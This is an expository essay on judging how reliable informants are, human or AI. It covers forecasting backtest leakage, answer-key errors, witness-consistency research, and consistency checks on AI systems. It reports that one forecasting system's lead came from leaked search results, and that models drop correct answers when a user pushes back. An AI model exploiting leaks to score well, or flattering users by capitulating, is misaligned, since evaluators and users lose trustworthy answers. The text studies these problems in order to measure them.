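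They estimated that about 1.65% of all search results leaked something. A forecaster may read many results for each question. If it read 50 and leaks were spread at random, 56% of questions would have at least one leak. The team therefore tested how much the leaks could affect the Brier score. Removing every flagged response changed it from 0.1159 to 0.1161 (before some final adjustments). Treating the system as if it had answered 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. These small changes are reassuring, but all three scores still include the leaks that the checker missed.

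Leakage can also change which model looks best. On a different set of questions, a version of the system built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108, well ahead of the next best model at 0.120. The team then found that 17% of that version's searches had returned leaks, affecting 57% of the questions, and called its lead a "mirage". A backtest can reward a model for finding leaks, and better search skills may make this problem worse.

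The only complete protection against leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as live forecasting contests do. For a week in August 2025, the team ran the system every night on questions still open on a prediction market, without showing it the market's prices. By August 26, 64 of these questions had closed. The system's Brier score on them was 0.100, and the market's was 0.111. This difference means little with so few questions. If score differences vary as much as in the earlier examples, it would take about 1,300 questions for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors. The live test does make it less likely that leaks explain the system's good results, because the system did at least as well against the market as it had in a backtest on similar questions.

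### Errors in the answer key

The evaluator's own answers may be wrong. In tau-bench, a test of AI agents handling simulated customer service requests, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some had a wrong answer in the key, and others had ambiguous instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. The agents were much more accurate and better calibrated on the sound tasks. An agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when its correct answer is marked wrong.

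Errors in an answer key can give an informant a worse score for reporting its confidence honestly. Suppose 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, and an informant knows every true answer. If it assigns each true answer a probability of 99.9%, its average log score is −0.139. If it says 98%, its score is −0.098, which is better, although it is understating what it knows.

This problem grows as informants improve, because a smaller share of their disagreements with the key comes from their own mistakes. If a key is wrong on 4% of questions and an informant on 2%, about two thirds of the disagreements come from errors in the key.

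Rechecking only the answers marked wrong creates a new bias in the informant's favor, because it corrects only the marking errors that hurt the informant. An evaluator should also recheck some of the answers marked right. If an informant repeatedly gives the same unusual wrong answers as the key, it may have seen the key.

### Rules for a sound seed set

1. Take the questions from the field where the evaluator needs help. Colson and Cooke warn against general knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than anyone else and the results don't predict performance in their own field.
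2. Use answers that the informant can't look up, such as those in forthcoming reports, unpublished data or a new analysis of old data.
3. For an AI system, prefer events that happen after the test. In a backtest, use events from after the model's release and a saved archive of old pages instead of a live search engine. Drop any question unless every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.
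4. Include cases where the right answer is "no" or "nothing there", so that the test reveals false alarms as well as misses.
5. Mix the seed questions with real ones, and include some on which a lie would pay. An opportunist who can recognise a test will be honest until it is over.
6. Have someone who doesn't know the answers ask the questions.
7. Use enough questions, on unrelated matters. An expert whose 90% intervals really catch only 70% of true values has a 35% chance of failing a test of ten questions at the 5% level, and an 84% chance with 30.
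8. Have two people work out each answer separately, and remove ambiguous questions before seeing how anyone did on them.
9. Replace questions once they have been used, because informants talk to each other and published tests end up in training data.

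## Questioning people: what consistency and inconsistency show

An evaluator with no seed questions can still ask an informant about the same events twice, or question two informants separately, and compare the answers. In a survey of experienced professionals by the psychologists Leif Strömwall and Pär Anders Granhag, 82% of police officers, 72% of prosecutors and 74% of judges said that truth-tellers' stories are more consistent than liars'. A standard US federal instruction tells jurors to consider whether a witness has testified inconsistently. A 1991 manual advises trial lawyers to find a true inconsistency in a witness's evidence or to manufacture one.

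"Inconsistent" can mean several things. An informant may contradict an earlier answer, leave out something mentioned before, or add something new. Two informants may disagree with each other, or a statement may conflict with physical evidence. These kinds of inconsistency differ greatly in how much they reveal about errors and lies.

### Witnesses who change their answers

Ronald Fisher and other psychologists have studied honest mistakes using filmed or staged events, so that they know what really happened. Their witnesses, usually college students, answered questions within half an hour of the event and again up to two weeks later. In an experiment that Gilbert and Fisher published in 2006, the accuracy of an answer depended on how it had changed between the interviews:

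| Type of answer | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same both times | "Clean-shaven", then "clean-shaven" | 95% |
| Left out the second time | "Clean-shaven", then no answer | 93% |
| Added the second time | No answer, then "clean-shaven" | 87% |
| Contradicted | "Clean-shaven", then "bearded" | 49% |

Contradictory answers can't be more than 50% accurate on average, because at least one of each pair must be wrong. Most details that witnesses added later were correct, although lawyers often treat such details as picked up from somebody else. A new question can bring back a memory that the first one didn't. Some other experiments found added details to be less accurate, so these details deserve a little more caution than answers that stay the same. CREST's *When does inconsistency matter*, a guide for investigators, advises identifying the type of inconsistency before judging accuracy.

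A contradiction on one point is a poor guide to the rest of a witness's testimony. Across several experiments, the correlation between how often witnesses contradicted themselves and how often they were wrong was generally between 0 and 0.35. Even at 0.35, contradictions account for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy between witnesses. At Gilbert and Fisher's rates, a witness who contradicts herself on four of 50 statements would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 95% for a witness who never contradicts herself.

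The likely explanation is that people remember different parts of an event almost independently. *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999) reports an experiment in which witnesses to a bank robbery described the robbers, the bystanders, what each group did, and the objects involved. Accuracy on one of these subjects did not predict accuracy on the others, so a witness who is wrong about a beard may well be right about the gun. The number of contradictions did, however, help somewhat to predict overall accuracy.

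Some people remember events better than others. In *Can within-individual consistency in episodic recall be used*, witnesses saw a crime and a separate "probe" event, and those who remembered one accurately tended to remember the other accurately, though mostly for central details. The probe event works like a set of seed questions, and it tests the witness's memory more directly than counting contradictions does.

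### Why liars can be as consistent as truth-tellers

Granhag and Strömwall suggested in 1999 that a liar who expects people to look for inconsistencies will prepare a story, remember what he said and repeat it. In their account, an honest person tends to assume that the truth will be obvious and reconstructs the event from memory each time, so some details drop out and others appear.

Cahill, Fisher and Rivard tested the first half of this idea by leaving people in a waiting room for five minutes before an interview. Some had visited a campus bookstore, and others were going to pretend they had. While they waited, they could rate the cartoons in a book for humor. The liars rated fewer cartoons, and more of them said they had spent the time rehearsing.

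Rehearsal can make two liars agree more closely than two honest people. In 1994 Wagenaar and Dalderop sent six pairs of people to a zoo and asked six other pairs to invent a visit, then interviewed everyone separately. Partners' accounts were about twice as likely to agree if they were lying as if they were telling the truth. Pairs of children and young teenagers agree more when they are telling the truth, perhaps because they are worse at coordinating a story.

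*What does consistency reveal about credibility* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It compares liars and truth-tellers using g, the difference between their average scores in standard deviations. Liars were slightly less consistent within a single statement (g = 0.22), mainly because of rare contradictions. Liars and truth-tellers were about equally consistent across two statements by the same person (0.05). Liars in a group contradicted each other somewhat more than truth-tellers in a group did (0.39), but the difference was not statistically significant. Only conflict with outside evidence separated liars from truth-tellers well (1.38).

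### How little a weak cue changes the odds

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a suspect is lying, and then notices that his statement is more inconsistent than average. She can work out how much this should change her estimate by converting the gap of 0.22 into a likelihood ratio.

If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the midpoint between their averages is 0.11 standard deviations from each. About 54.4% of liars and 45.6% of truth-tellers will be on the inconsistent side of that midpoint.

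Likelihood ratio = 0.544 / 0.456 ≈ 1.19

Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 1.19 gives a probability of 34%. If the suspect had been on the consistent side, the probability would have fallen to 26%. The same calculation for the other gaps gives:

| What the investigator compares | Gap (g) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of lying, up from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 | 1.04 | 31% |
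| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 1.19 | 34% |
| Statements by different people | 0.39 | 1.37 | 37% |
| Statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 3.08 | 57% |

Splitting suspects at the midpoint ignores how inconsistent they are, but even an extreme score is weak evidence when the gap between liars and truth-tellers is small. A suspect who is two standard deviations beyond the midpoint on within-statement consistency has a likelihood ratio of about 1.55, which raises a 30% probability of lying only to 40%. A flat contradiction could deserve more weight, since contradictions account for most of the gap. In some experiments inconsistent answers had likelihood ratios between 4 and 8.4, but all of these experiments used an artificial task or an interviewer who deliberately made it harder to lie.

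### Questions the informant did not expect

Rehearsal helps a liar only if they anticipate the questions. An interviewer can therefore ask questions that anyone who was present could answer but few people would think to prepare for.

*Outsmarting the Liars*, by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, describes a 2009 test of this method. Some pairs of people had lunch together at a restaurant, and others only pretended they had. All of them had time to prepare before an interviewer questioned each person alone. She began with questions they would expect, such as what they did in the restaurant. She then moved to unexpected ones, such as where the closest diners were sitting and who finished eating first, and asked for a sketch of the room. The researchers measured how well the partners' answers matched. With the expected questions, they could tell honest pairs from lying ones no better than chance,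 but with the unexpected questions they classified up to 80% of pairs correctly.

The method can also work on one person, if the interviewer asks for the same information in two forms. Leins, Fisher and Vrij had some people carry out tasks in a room, such as turning on a radio, while others only pretended to. Each person described the room twice, each time either in words or in a sketch. Honest people were highly consistent even when they switched forms. Liars were much less consistent when they switched, presumably because they had memorized some sentences and had no mental picture of a room.

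Checking whether an informant sincerely holds an opinion takes a different kind of unexpected question. The interviewer asks the informant to argue for the stated view, then against it. Most people can say more for their real opinion than against it, so a liar often does surprisingly well on the second question. Vrij and colleagues report an experiment in which this method correctly classified 75% of truth-tellers and 78% of liars.

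These percentages mostly come from researchers analysing the answers afterwards. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) tested whether interviewers notice the difference at the time. Sixty students moved boxes between two campus buildings, and 60 others pretended to have done it. Ten trained doctoral students interviewed them using fixed lists of expected and unexpected questions, and immediately judged who was lying. Unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance, but a separate group who read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions were unexpected, especially if they were about places and times.

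The same distinction weakens a well-known figure for this family of techniques. An earlier meta-analysis found that they classified people correctly 71% of the time, against 56% for standard interviews. Parkhouse and Ormerod cite a critique by Levine and colleagues, who showed that the 71% combined two kinds of result. Statistical classification of the answers was right 78% of the time, but human judges were right only 62% of the time. An interviewer should therefore record the answers and compare them later, when she isn't busy thinking of the next question.

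### Holding back evidence until the account is fixed

If the evaluator has evidence that the informant doesn't know about, she can learn more by keeping it back. Suppose a security camera filmed a suspect's car near a burglary on Sunday afternoon. An interviewer who mentions this at the start lets a guilty suspect invent an innocent reason for the drive. The technique called strategic use of evidence avoids this in four steps:

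1. Before the interview, list the innocent explanations for the evidence, such as a friend borrowing the car.
2. Ask an open question that doesn't reveal the evidence: "What did you do last Sunday afternoon?"
3. Ask specific questions that would bring out each innocent explanation, such as whether the suspect or anyone else drove the car.
4. Reveal the evidence and ask the suspect to explain any conflict. The interviewer can do this gradually, saying first that she has information about the car and only later that a camera filmed it on a particular street.

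An innocent driver has little reason to hide the trip and will probably mention it by the third step. A guilty one is more likely to avoid the subject or deny driving.

Hartwig and colleagues tested the technique in 2006 with 82 police trainees, each of whom interviewed one suspect in a mock theft. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. If an investigator starts with a 30% probability that a suspect is lying, a verdict of "lying" raises it to 71% when the interviewer is trained, but only to 35% when the interviewer is untrained. The trained group's likelihood ratio of 5.7 is uncertain because it is based on only three wrong accusations among 20 innocent suspects, and three more would have halved it.

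Later studies support the basic effect but leave its size in doubt. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) finds that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more when the interviewer reveals it late or gradually. It also finds signs that small studies reported larger effects, which often happens when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (Polman, Luther and colleagues, 2024) also finds more contradictions with late disclosure, among 101 people playing thieves. Holding back the evidence did not make them reveal more new information, and the experiment couldn't measure false accusations because it included no innocent suspects.

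Most of the "suspects" in this research were students whom an experimenter had told to lie, with little to lose if they failed. Experienced criminals may guess that the police are withholding evidence. The technique also depends on the evidence being accurate. If the camera's clock was wrong by a day, an honest suspect will contradict the evidence and look guilty.

### Asking for details that someone could check

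Liars want to give plenty of detail to make their stories convincing, but details can also expose them. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher suggested that liars therefore give details nobody can check, such as a rabbit running past in an empty park. In their method, the verifiability approach, the interviewer tells the informant that she will look for checkable details, then counts the ones the informant provides. These include details that involve an identifiable person or that a camera or bank card might have recorded. The announcement should help honest people more, since they have more checkable details to offer than liars do.

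In the original experiment, published in 2014, truth-tellers gave an average of 17.9 checkable details and liars 7.0, a gap of 1.14 standard deviations. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 72 participants and a preregistered plan. The liars stole and copied an exam, while the truth-tellers went about their normal business on campus for 15 minutes. Both groups then wrote a statement claiming to have done only normal things. This time truth-tellers gave an average of 7.2 checkable details and liars 3.8, a gap of 0.50 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen truth-teller has about a 64% chance of giving more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar.

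Two meta-analyses give similar figures. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) puts the gap at 0.49, and *The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, puts it at 0.42. The first found a larger gap for alibis but a smaller one when participants had an incentive to seem credible, which is worrying because real liars nearly always have one. Independent evidence is also scarce. Verschuere and colleagues note that each of the 13 earlier published reports they knew of had at least one of the method's three inventors as a co-author.

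Verschuere and colleagues also found that counting all the details, checkable or not, separated the groups better, with a gap of 0.80. The same was true of the original data. This is a strong objection to counting checkable details, but not to asking for them. The researchers counted these details without checking them, and fewer than half of the participants thought it likely that anyone would check. An evaluator who phones the café named in an alibi can find out whether the informant was there, which is much more useful than knowing how many checkable details he gave.

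### When questioning makes honest answers worse

The restaurant questions gave no hint of what the interviewer wanted to hear, but questions in cross-examination often do. *Disorder in the courtroom* (2016) lists questions that defense lawyers have put to children, including "It would have been pretty dark, was it?" *Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children* reviews studies of court transcripts from several countries, which show that lawyers rely heavily on leading, repeated and complicated questions.

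According to *Cross examination*, a study of real sexual abuse trials found that 75% of child witnesses aged 5 to 13 changed at least one part of their testimony under cross-examination. Some withdrew their allegations completely. Nobody had an independent record of what happened, so we can't tell from the transcripts whether the changes were corrections or new errors.

In one experiment, five- and six-year-olds visited a police station and answered questions about it a few days later. An interviewer then challenged their answers in the style of a cross-examiner, either within days or after eight months. The children's accuracy fell significantly in both cases. In a similar experiment, nine- and ten-year-olds were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they changed over 40% of their right answers, and their overall accuracy fell.

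Suppose a child answers 25 yes/no questions and gets 20 right. If cross-examination makes her change 40% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones, she gets eight more wrong and corrects three, so her accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. A lawyer can point to the 11 changed answers as proof that her first account was unreliable, although eight of them were right the first time.

Even a neutral question can have this effect if the person asking seems to know the answer. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) found that four- and five-year-olds were more likely to change an answer when a knowledgeable adult repeated the question than when an ignorant one did. The children's response is sensible, since an adult who knows the answer has little reason to ask again unless the first answer was wrong. But an interviewer who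 repeats a question to test a child's consistency may cause the child to change the answer.

Preparing children for questioning may help. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, children's accuracy was 85% under appropriate questioning and 59% under suggestive questioning, and those who corrected the interviewer's mistakes tended to be more accurate. Beforehand, an interviewer can explain that she wasn't there and may get things wrong, then make a harmless mistake, such as misstating the child's age, so that the child can practice correcting her.

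## Checking an AI system's answers against each other

A witness who tells the same story twice may be remembering the event or only the first telling. AI systems are easier to test in this respect. An evaluator can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times in separate sessions, and unless the chatbot saves information between sessions, no answer can copy an earlier one.

A user can check a chatbot's answers against each other in three ways without knowing the right answer. Suppose the chatbot tells her that a healthy adult can take at most 4 grams of paracetamol a day. She can repeat the question word for word, reword it, or ask a question whose answer follows from the first answer, such as how many 500-milligram tablets the same adult can take in a day. If the chatbot says ten tablets, at least one of its answers is wrong, because 4 grams is eight tablets.

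### Repeating the question

Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently AI agents succeed or fail when they repeat a task. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks: the 26 sound customer service tasks in tau-bench, and 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files. Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of the five runs that succeeded on a task, then:

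Outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Over five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that succeeds four times out of five on every task therefore has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 0.36. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same accuracy but a consistency of 1. The second agent is easier to use safely, because the evaluator can learn which tasks not to give it. Low scores partly reflect chance, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs.

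Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues also asked how confident it was. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. On tasks like GAIA's, an evaluator could trust such a model's average confidence and still not know which answers to check. The team tested only one agent design on each benchmark, so the same models might behave differently in other software.

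### Rewording the question

Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model write five rewordings of each task, and divided the agents' accuracy on these by their accuracy on the original wording. Some models lost much more accuracy than others. Surprisingly, most agents coped well with simulated technical failures, such as a tool that timed out, but many did worse when a task was reworded. The ratio can miss instability, because an agent gets a perfect score if it fails ten tasks it solved in the original wording and solves ten it had failed.

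Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined repetition with small changes to the question. They wrote 136 families of four similar, easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave each question to 18 models six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 runs had to be right. Small differences between models on single tries became large on whole families. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 7 percentage points on single tries and by 29 points on whole families.

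If the top five models' errors had fallen at random, they would have got only about 60% of families entirely right (0.969¹⁶). They did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. The other half came from questions it got right only some of the time, and repeating a question can expose only these errors.

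Rewording a question can expose some of the stable errors. Among the 12 best models, most of the families of four questions that had any errors had them on just one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. But some changes to a question also change its right answer, so the evaluator has to work out how the answers should differ before she compares them.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so these figures don't show how often the models fail on everyday questions. Individual volunteers, working without tools, got 91% of the original questions right. They didn't take the 16-run test, but someone who made random mistakes at the same rate would pass it only about 21% of the time.

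### Questions that logic ties together

In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using logic to check an AI system's answers when its judges lack the knowledge to check them directly. Someone who can't tell whether a forecast for 2028 is any good can still notice that it contradicts another one. The three researchers found that GPT-4 failed even simple checks, such as whether its probabilities for an event and for the event's opposite added up to 100%.

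Each of their checks had its own scoring scale. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced these scales with a single measure based on arbitrage, which means making a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader sells it one ticket on each party for 60 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, since only one party can win, keeping at least 20 cents.

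In the version that Paleka and colleagues use, the trader replaces the forecasts with better ones and earns the improvement in the total log score. If one of the two parties must win, the trader does best by moving both forecasts from 60% to 50%. Whichever party wins, the trader earns:

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.18 + 0.22 = 0.04

The trader loses 0.18 on the party that wins and gains 0.22 on the party that loses. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the trader's guaranteed gain is at least 0.01, which is about the gain allowed by forecasts of 50% and 60% that should total 100%. Contradictions near certainty count as more serious under this measure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they allow a guaranteed gain of 0.057.

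Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight language models from 2024. They correlated each forecaster's average inconsistency with its Brier score on 242 questions from forecasting websites and on 1,000 questions written from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
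|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
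| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy on the website questions and nearly the best on the news questions. To apply it, the evaluator might ask for the chance that a government falls this year, the chance that taxes rise if it does, and the chance that both happen. If the first two answers are 40% and 50%, the third should be 20%. The check may work well because it's hard to pass without thinking. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase, consequence, conjunction and disjunction checks, but fails the conditional one because the third answer should be 25%.

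The negation and disjunction checks did not help predict accuracy on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The overall correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because better models tend to be better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores on the same two sets of questions at 0.55 and 0.38. The ten checks together predicted Brier scores only a little better than that exam did.

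Later work with newer models found a stronger connection between consistency and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One model gave 40% to a small fall, 38% to a small rise, and 82% to a small move in either direction, although the first two add up to only 78%. A trader could guarantee about 100 times as much profit from the least consistent model's mistakes as from the most consistent model's. Within this set, the more consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. The rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, though the differences in accuracy were small, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Adding irrelevant details to a question could increase inconsistency tenfold,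 so the result also depended on how the researchers asked.

### Making a forecaster consistent

Removing an inconsistent forecaster's contradictions is guaranteed to make it slightly more accurate. When the forecaster in the election example changes both forecasts from 60% to 50%, its average Brier score improves from 0.26 to 0.25 whichever party wins. But both forecasts may still be far from the truth.

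Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions in this way. It became more consistent on the checks used to correct it, but not reliably on the others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the reverse experiment, in which a small model was trained to forecast and then checked for consistency. The model's overall inconsistency fell by 15% on the arbitrage measure, but its negation errors rose by 46%.

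In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search the news still contradicted itself. Moving its forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction they measured but improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. They then trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the type, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is flawed, but finding out which one usually requires looking at the evidence.

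Yuan and colleagues asked an untrained language model to do the same job, and it produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but their Brier score was 4% worse than before. Evaluators should therefore be careful with consistency scores once developers start training for them.

### Turning repeated answers into a reliability level

Researchers have also used repetition to detect invented facts. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, compares several answers to the same request, on the theory that invented facts will vary more between answers than facts the model has learned. If a model hasn't learned an obscure chemist's birth year, for example, it may give 1871, 1884 and 1902 in three sessions. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues published the same year, groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary, so that "1871" and "in the year 1871" count as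 the same answer.

Both methods estimate how uncertain a model is, but neither tells the evaluator how often she can expect a stable answer to be right. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, adds a small set of questions with known answers to find this out. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the kind of question she will really ask, and find the right answers.
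2. Ask the system each question ten times in separate sessions.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, and pick the most common one.
4. Count how many of these most common answers are acceptable, and divide by the number of questions plus one.

If the most common answer is acceptable on 91 of 100 questions, the reliability level is 91/101, or 90%. This estimate may be too high if she was lucky with her sample. The 95% lower confidence limit on the system's true rate is about 85%, so she should use that figure if a mistake would have serious consequences.

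Mouzouni found levels between 66.5% and 96.8% for five models on five benchmarks. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on school mathematics (lower limit 92.9%) but only 69.9% on programming problems (lower limit 61.4%). The 96.8% is doubtful because GPT-4.1 marked its own answers on that benchmark without an answer key. In a separate test, it approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers, depending on the model and the benchmark, so a language model should mark the sample only if it has the right answers.

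If the most common answer isn't reliable enough, the evaluator can keep the top two or three, using the sample to determine how many she needs. A theorem guarantees that at least 90% of the time, or at another rate she chooses, the list will either contain an acceptable answer or carry a warning that the right one may be missing. But the warning was often uninformative because, on three of the five benchmarks, it appeared on 72% to 90% of questions, including every question on which GPT-4.1 had given the same answer ten times.

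This method relies mostly on the known answers. Taking the most common of 20 answers instead of one reduced GPT-4.1's error rate from 6.4% to 4.6% on school mathematics, and only from 21.2% to 20.0% on a test of academic knowledge. The certificate also stops applying if the developer updates the system or the evaluator starts asking a different kind of question.

### Challenging a correct answer

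Many users check a chatbot's answer by asking "Are you sure?" Laban and colleagues found in their FlipFlop experiment that this question makes models change their answers and lowers their accuracy. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), a reliable model would keep a right answer and change only a wrong one. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no new information made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones.

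*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, responded to various kinds of pushback. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time, and from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14% of the time. At those rates, if a user challenged every answer from a model that got 80 of 100 questions right, it would lose about 34 correct answers and gain about 3, so its accuracy would fall from 80% to about 49%. Like a child under cross-examination, such a model is usually more accurate before the challenge than after it.

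Larger models don't all behave this way. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled tests on eleven frontier models. When a question had a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. A single "flip rate" would count both as changed answers. The models' ranking when the user asserted the opposite answer also barely predicted their ranking when the user only expressed doubt.

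An evaluator can avoid these confusions by using seed questions and challenging right and wrong answers alike. She should count corrections and surrenders separately, and repeat the test without the challenge, as Huang and Zhang did, because some answers would have changed anyway. Suppose a model abandons 15% of its right answers after a challenge and 5% when she simply asks again. The challenge accounts for about 10 of those 15 percentage points. She can also present an argument instead of expressing doubt. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models by showing them a coherent case for a wrong option, without social pressure. This is closer to what happens when a model reads a persuasive but mistaken web page.

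If she only wants the best answer to a question she can't check, she should ask again in a new session instead of arguing with the first answer.

### When a system is consistently wrong

The main objection to all these checks is that a system can give the same wrong answer every time. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it, and a chatbot trained to recommend its developer's products will do so however the customer words the question. Logical checks have the same weakness. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

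Repeating a question can even make the final answer less reliable. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A user who asks once has a 40% chance of getting the right answer, but a user who asks 101 times and takes the most common answer has only about a 2% chance.

Stable errors may also make up a growing share of errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that inconsistent errors become much rarer as language models get larger, while errors that a model repeats stay about as common or become more common. All four types of detection method it tested struggled with these repeated errors. The repeated errors often differed between models, so asking a second model can expose some of them. But models also share weaknesses. On one spatial puzzle in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, though they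 rarely failed the other three versions.

The objection shows that consistency can't prove an answer right, but inconsistency can still set an upper limit on reliability. Suppose an evaluator asks 50 questions ten times each, and the most common answer to each question appears 8.5 times on average. If every question has only one right answer, at most 425 of the 500 answers can be right, so the evaluator knows without checking any of them that the system's accuracy in this test was no higher than 85%. Contradictory probabilities set a similar limit. If a forecaster gives two rival parties a 60% chance each of winning the same election, at least one of those forecasts is 10 or more points too high.

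For a single answer, disagreement is usually stronger evidence than agreement. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of questions and, when asked the same question several times, gives the same answer every time for 95% of the questions it gets right and half of those it gets wrong. Perfect agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and raises the probability that the answer is right from 90% to 94%. Any disagreement has a ratio of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and lowers that probability from 90% to 47%.

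## What an informant's admissions of its limits are worth

Repeating a question can reveal that a chatbot is unsure of its answer, but an evaluator could also ask it what it doesn't know. People tend to take admissions of ignorance as a sign of honesty. How much they are worth depends on what the informant loses by making them and whether anyone can check them.

### When admitting a weakness costs something

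A car dealer who says that the clutch is worn will probably get less money for the car. Suppose he says this about 30% of the cars that have a worn clutch and, by mistake, about 1% of those that don't. His admission then has a likelihood ratio of 30, so if 10% of his cars have worn clutches, it raises the probability that the clutch is worn to 77%. His silence has a ratio of 0.70/0.99, or 0.71, and lowers that probability only to 7%. An admission against the speaker's interests can therefore be strong evidence of a fault, even when silence is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

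The dealer's admission tells the buyer less about whether he is honest about the rest of the car. A dishonest dealer who knows that candour impresses people may point out a scratch she can see for herself, then lie about the gearbox. If dishonest dealers do this as often as honest ones point out scratches, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence of honesty. Similarly, if a chatbot ends every answer with a warning that it can make mistakes, the warning is true but doesn't help a reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

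Experts who depend on their reputations have a reason to hide their doubts. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who wants to seem well informed, and find that she typically won't report her evidence truthfully. For example, suppose everyone gives a recession a 10% chance, but an economist's private data, which are right 70% of the time, point to one. The probability of a recession is now 21%, about twice what everyone thinks, so her clients would like to know. But if she reports her data, there is a 79% chance that the economy will grow and her data will look unreliable, so she is safer repeating the general view. The result also holds when experts privately know something about their own accuracy, which is what an admission of limits would reveal.

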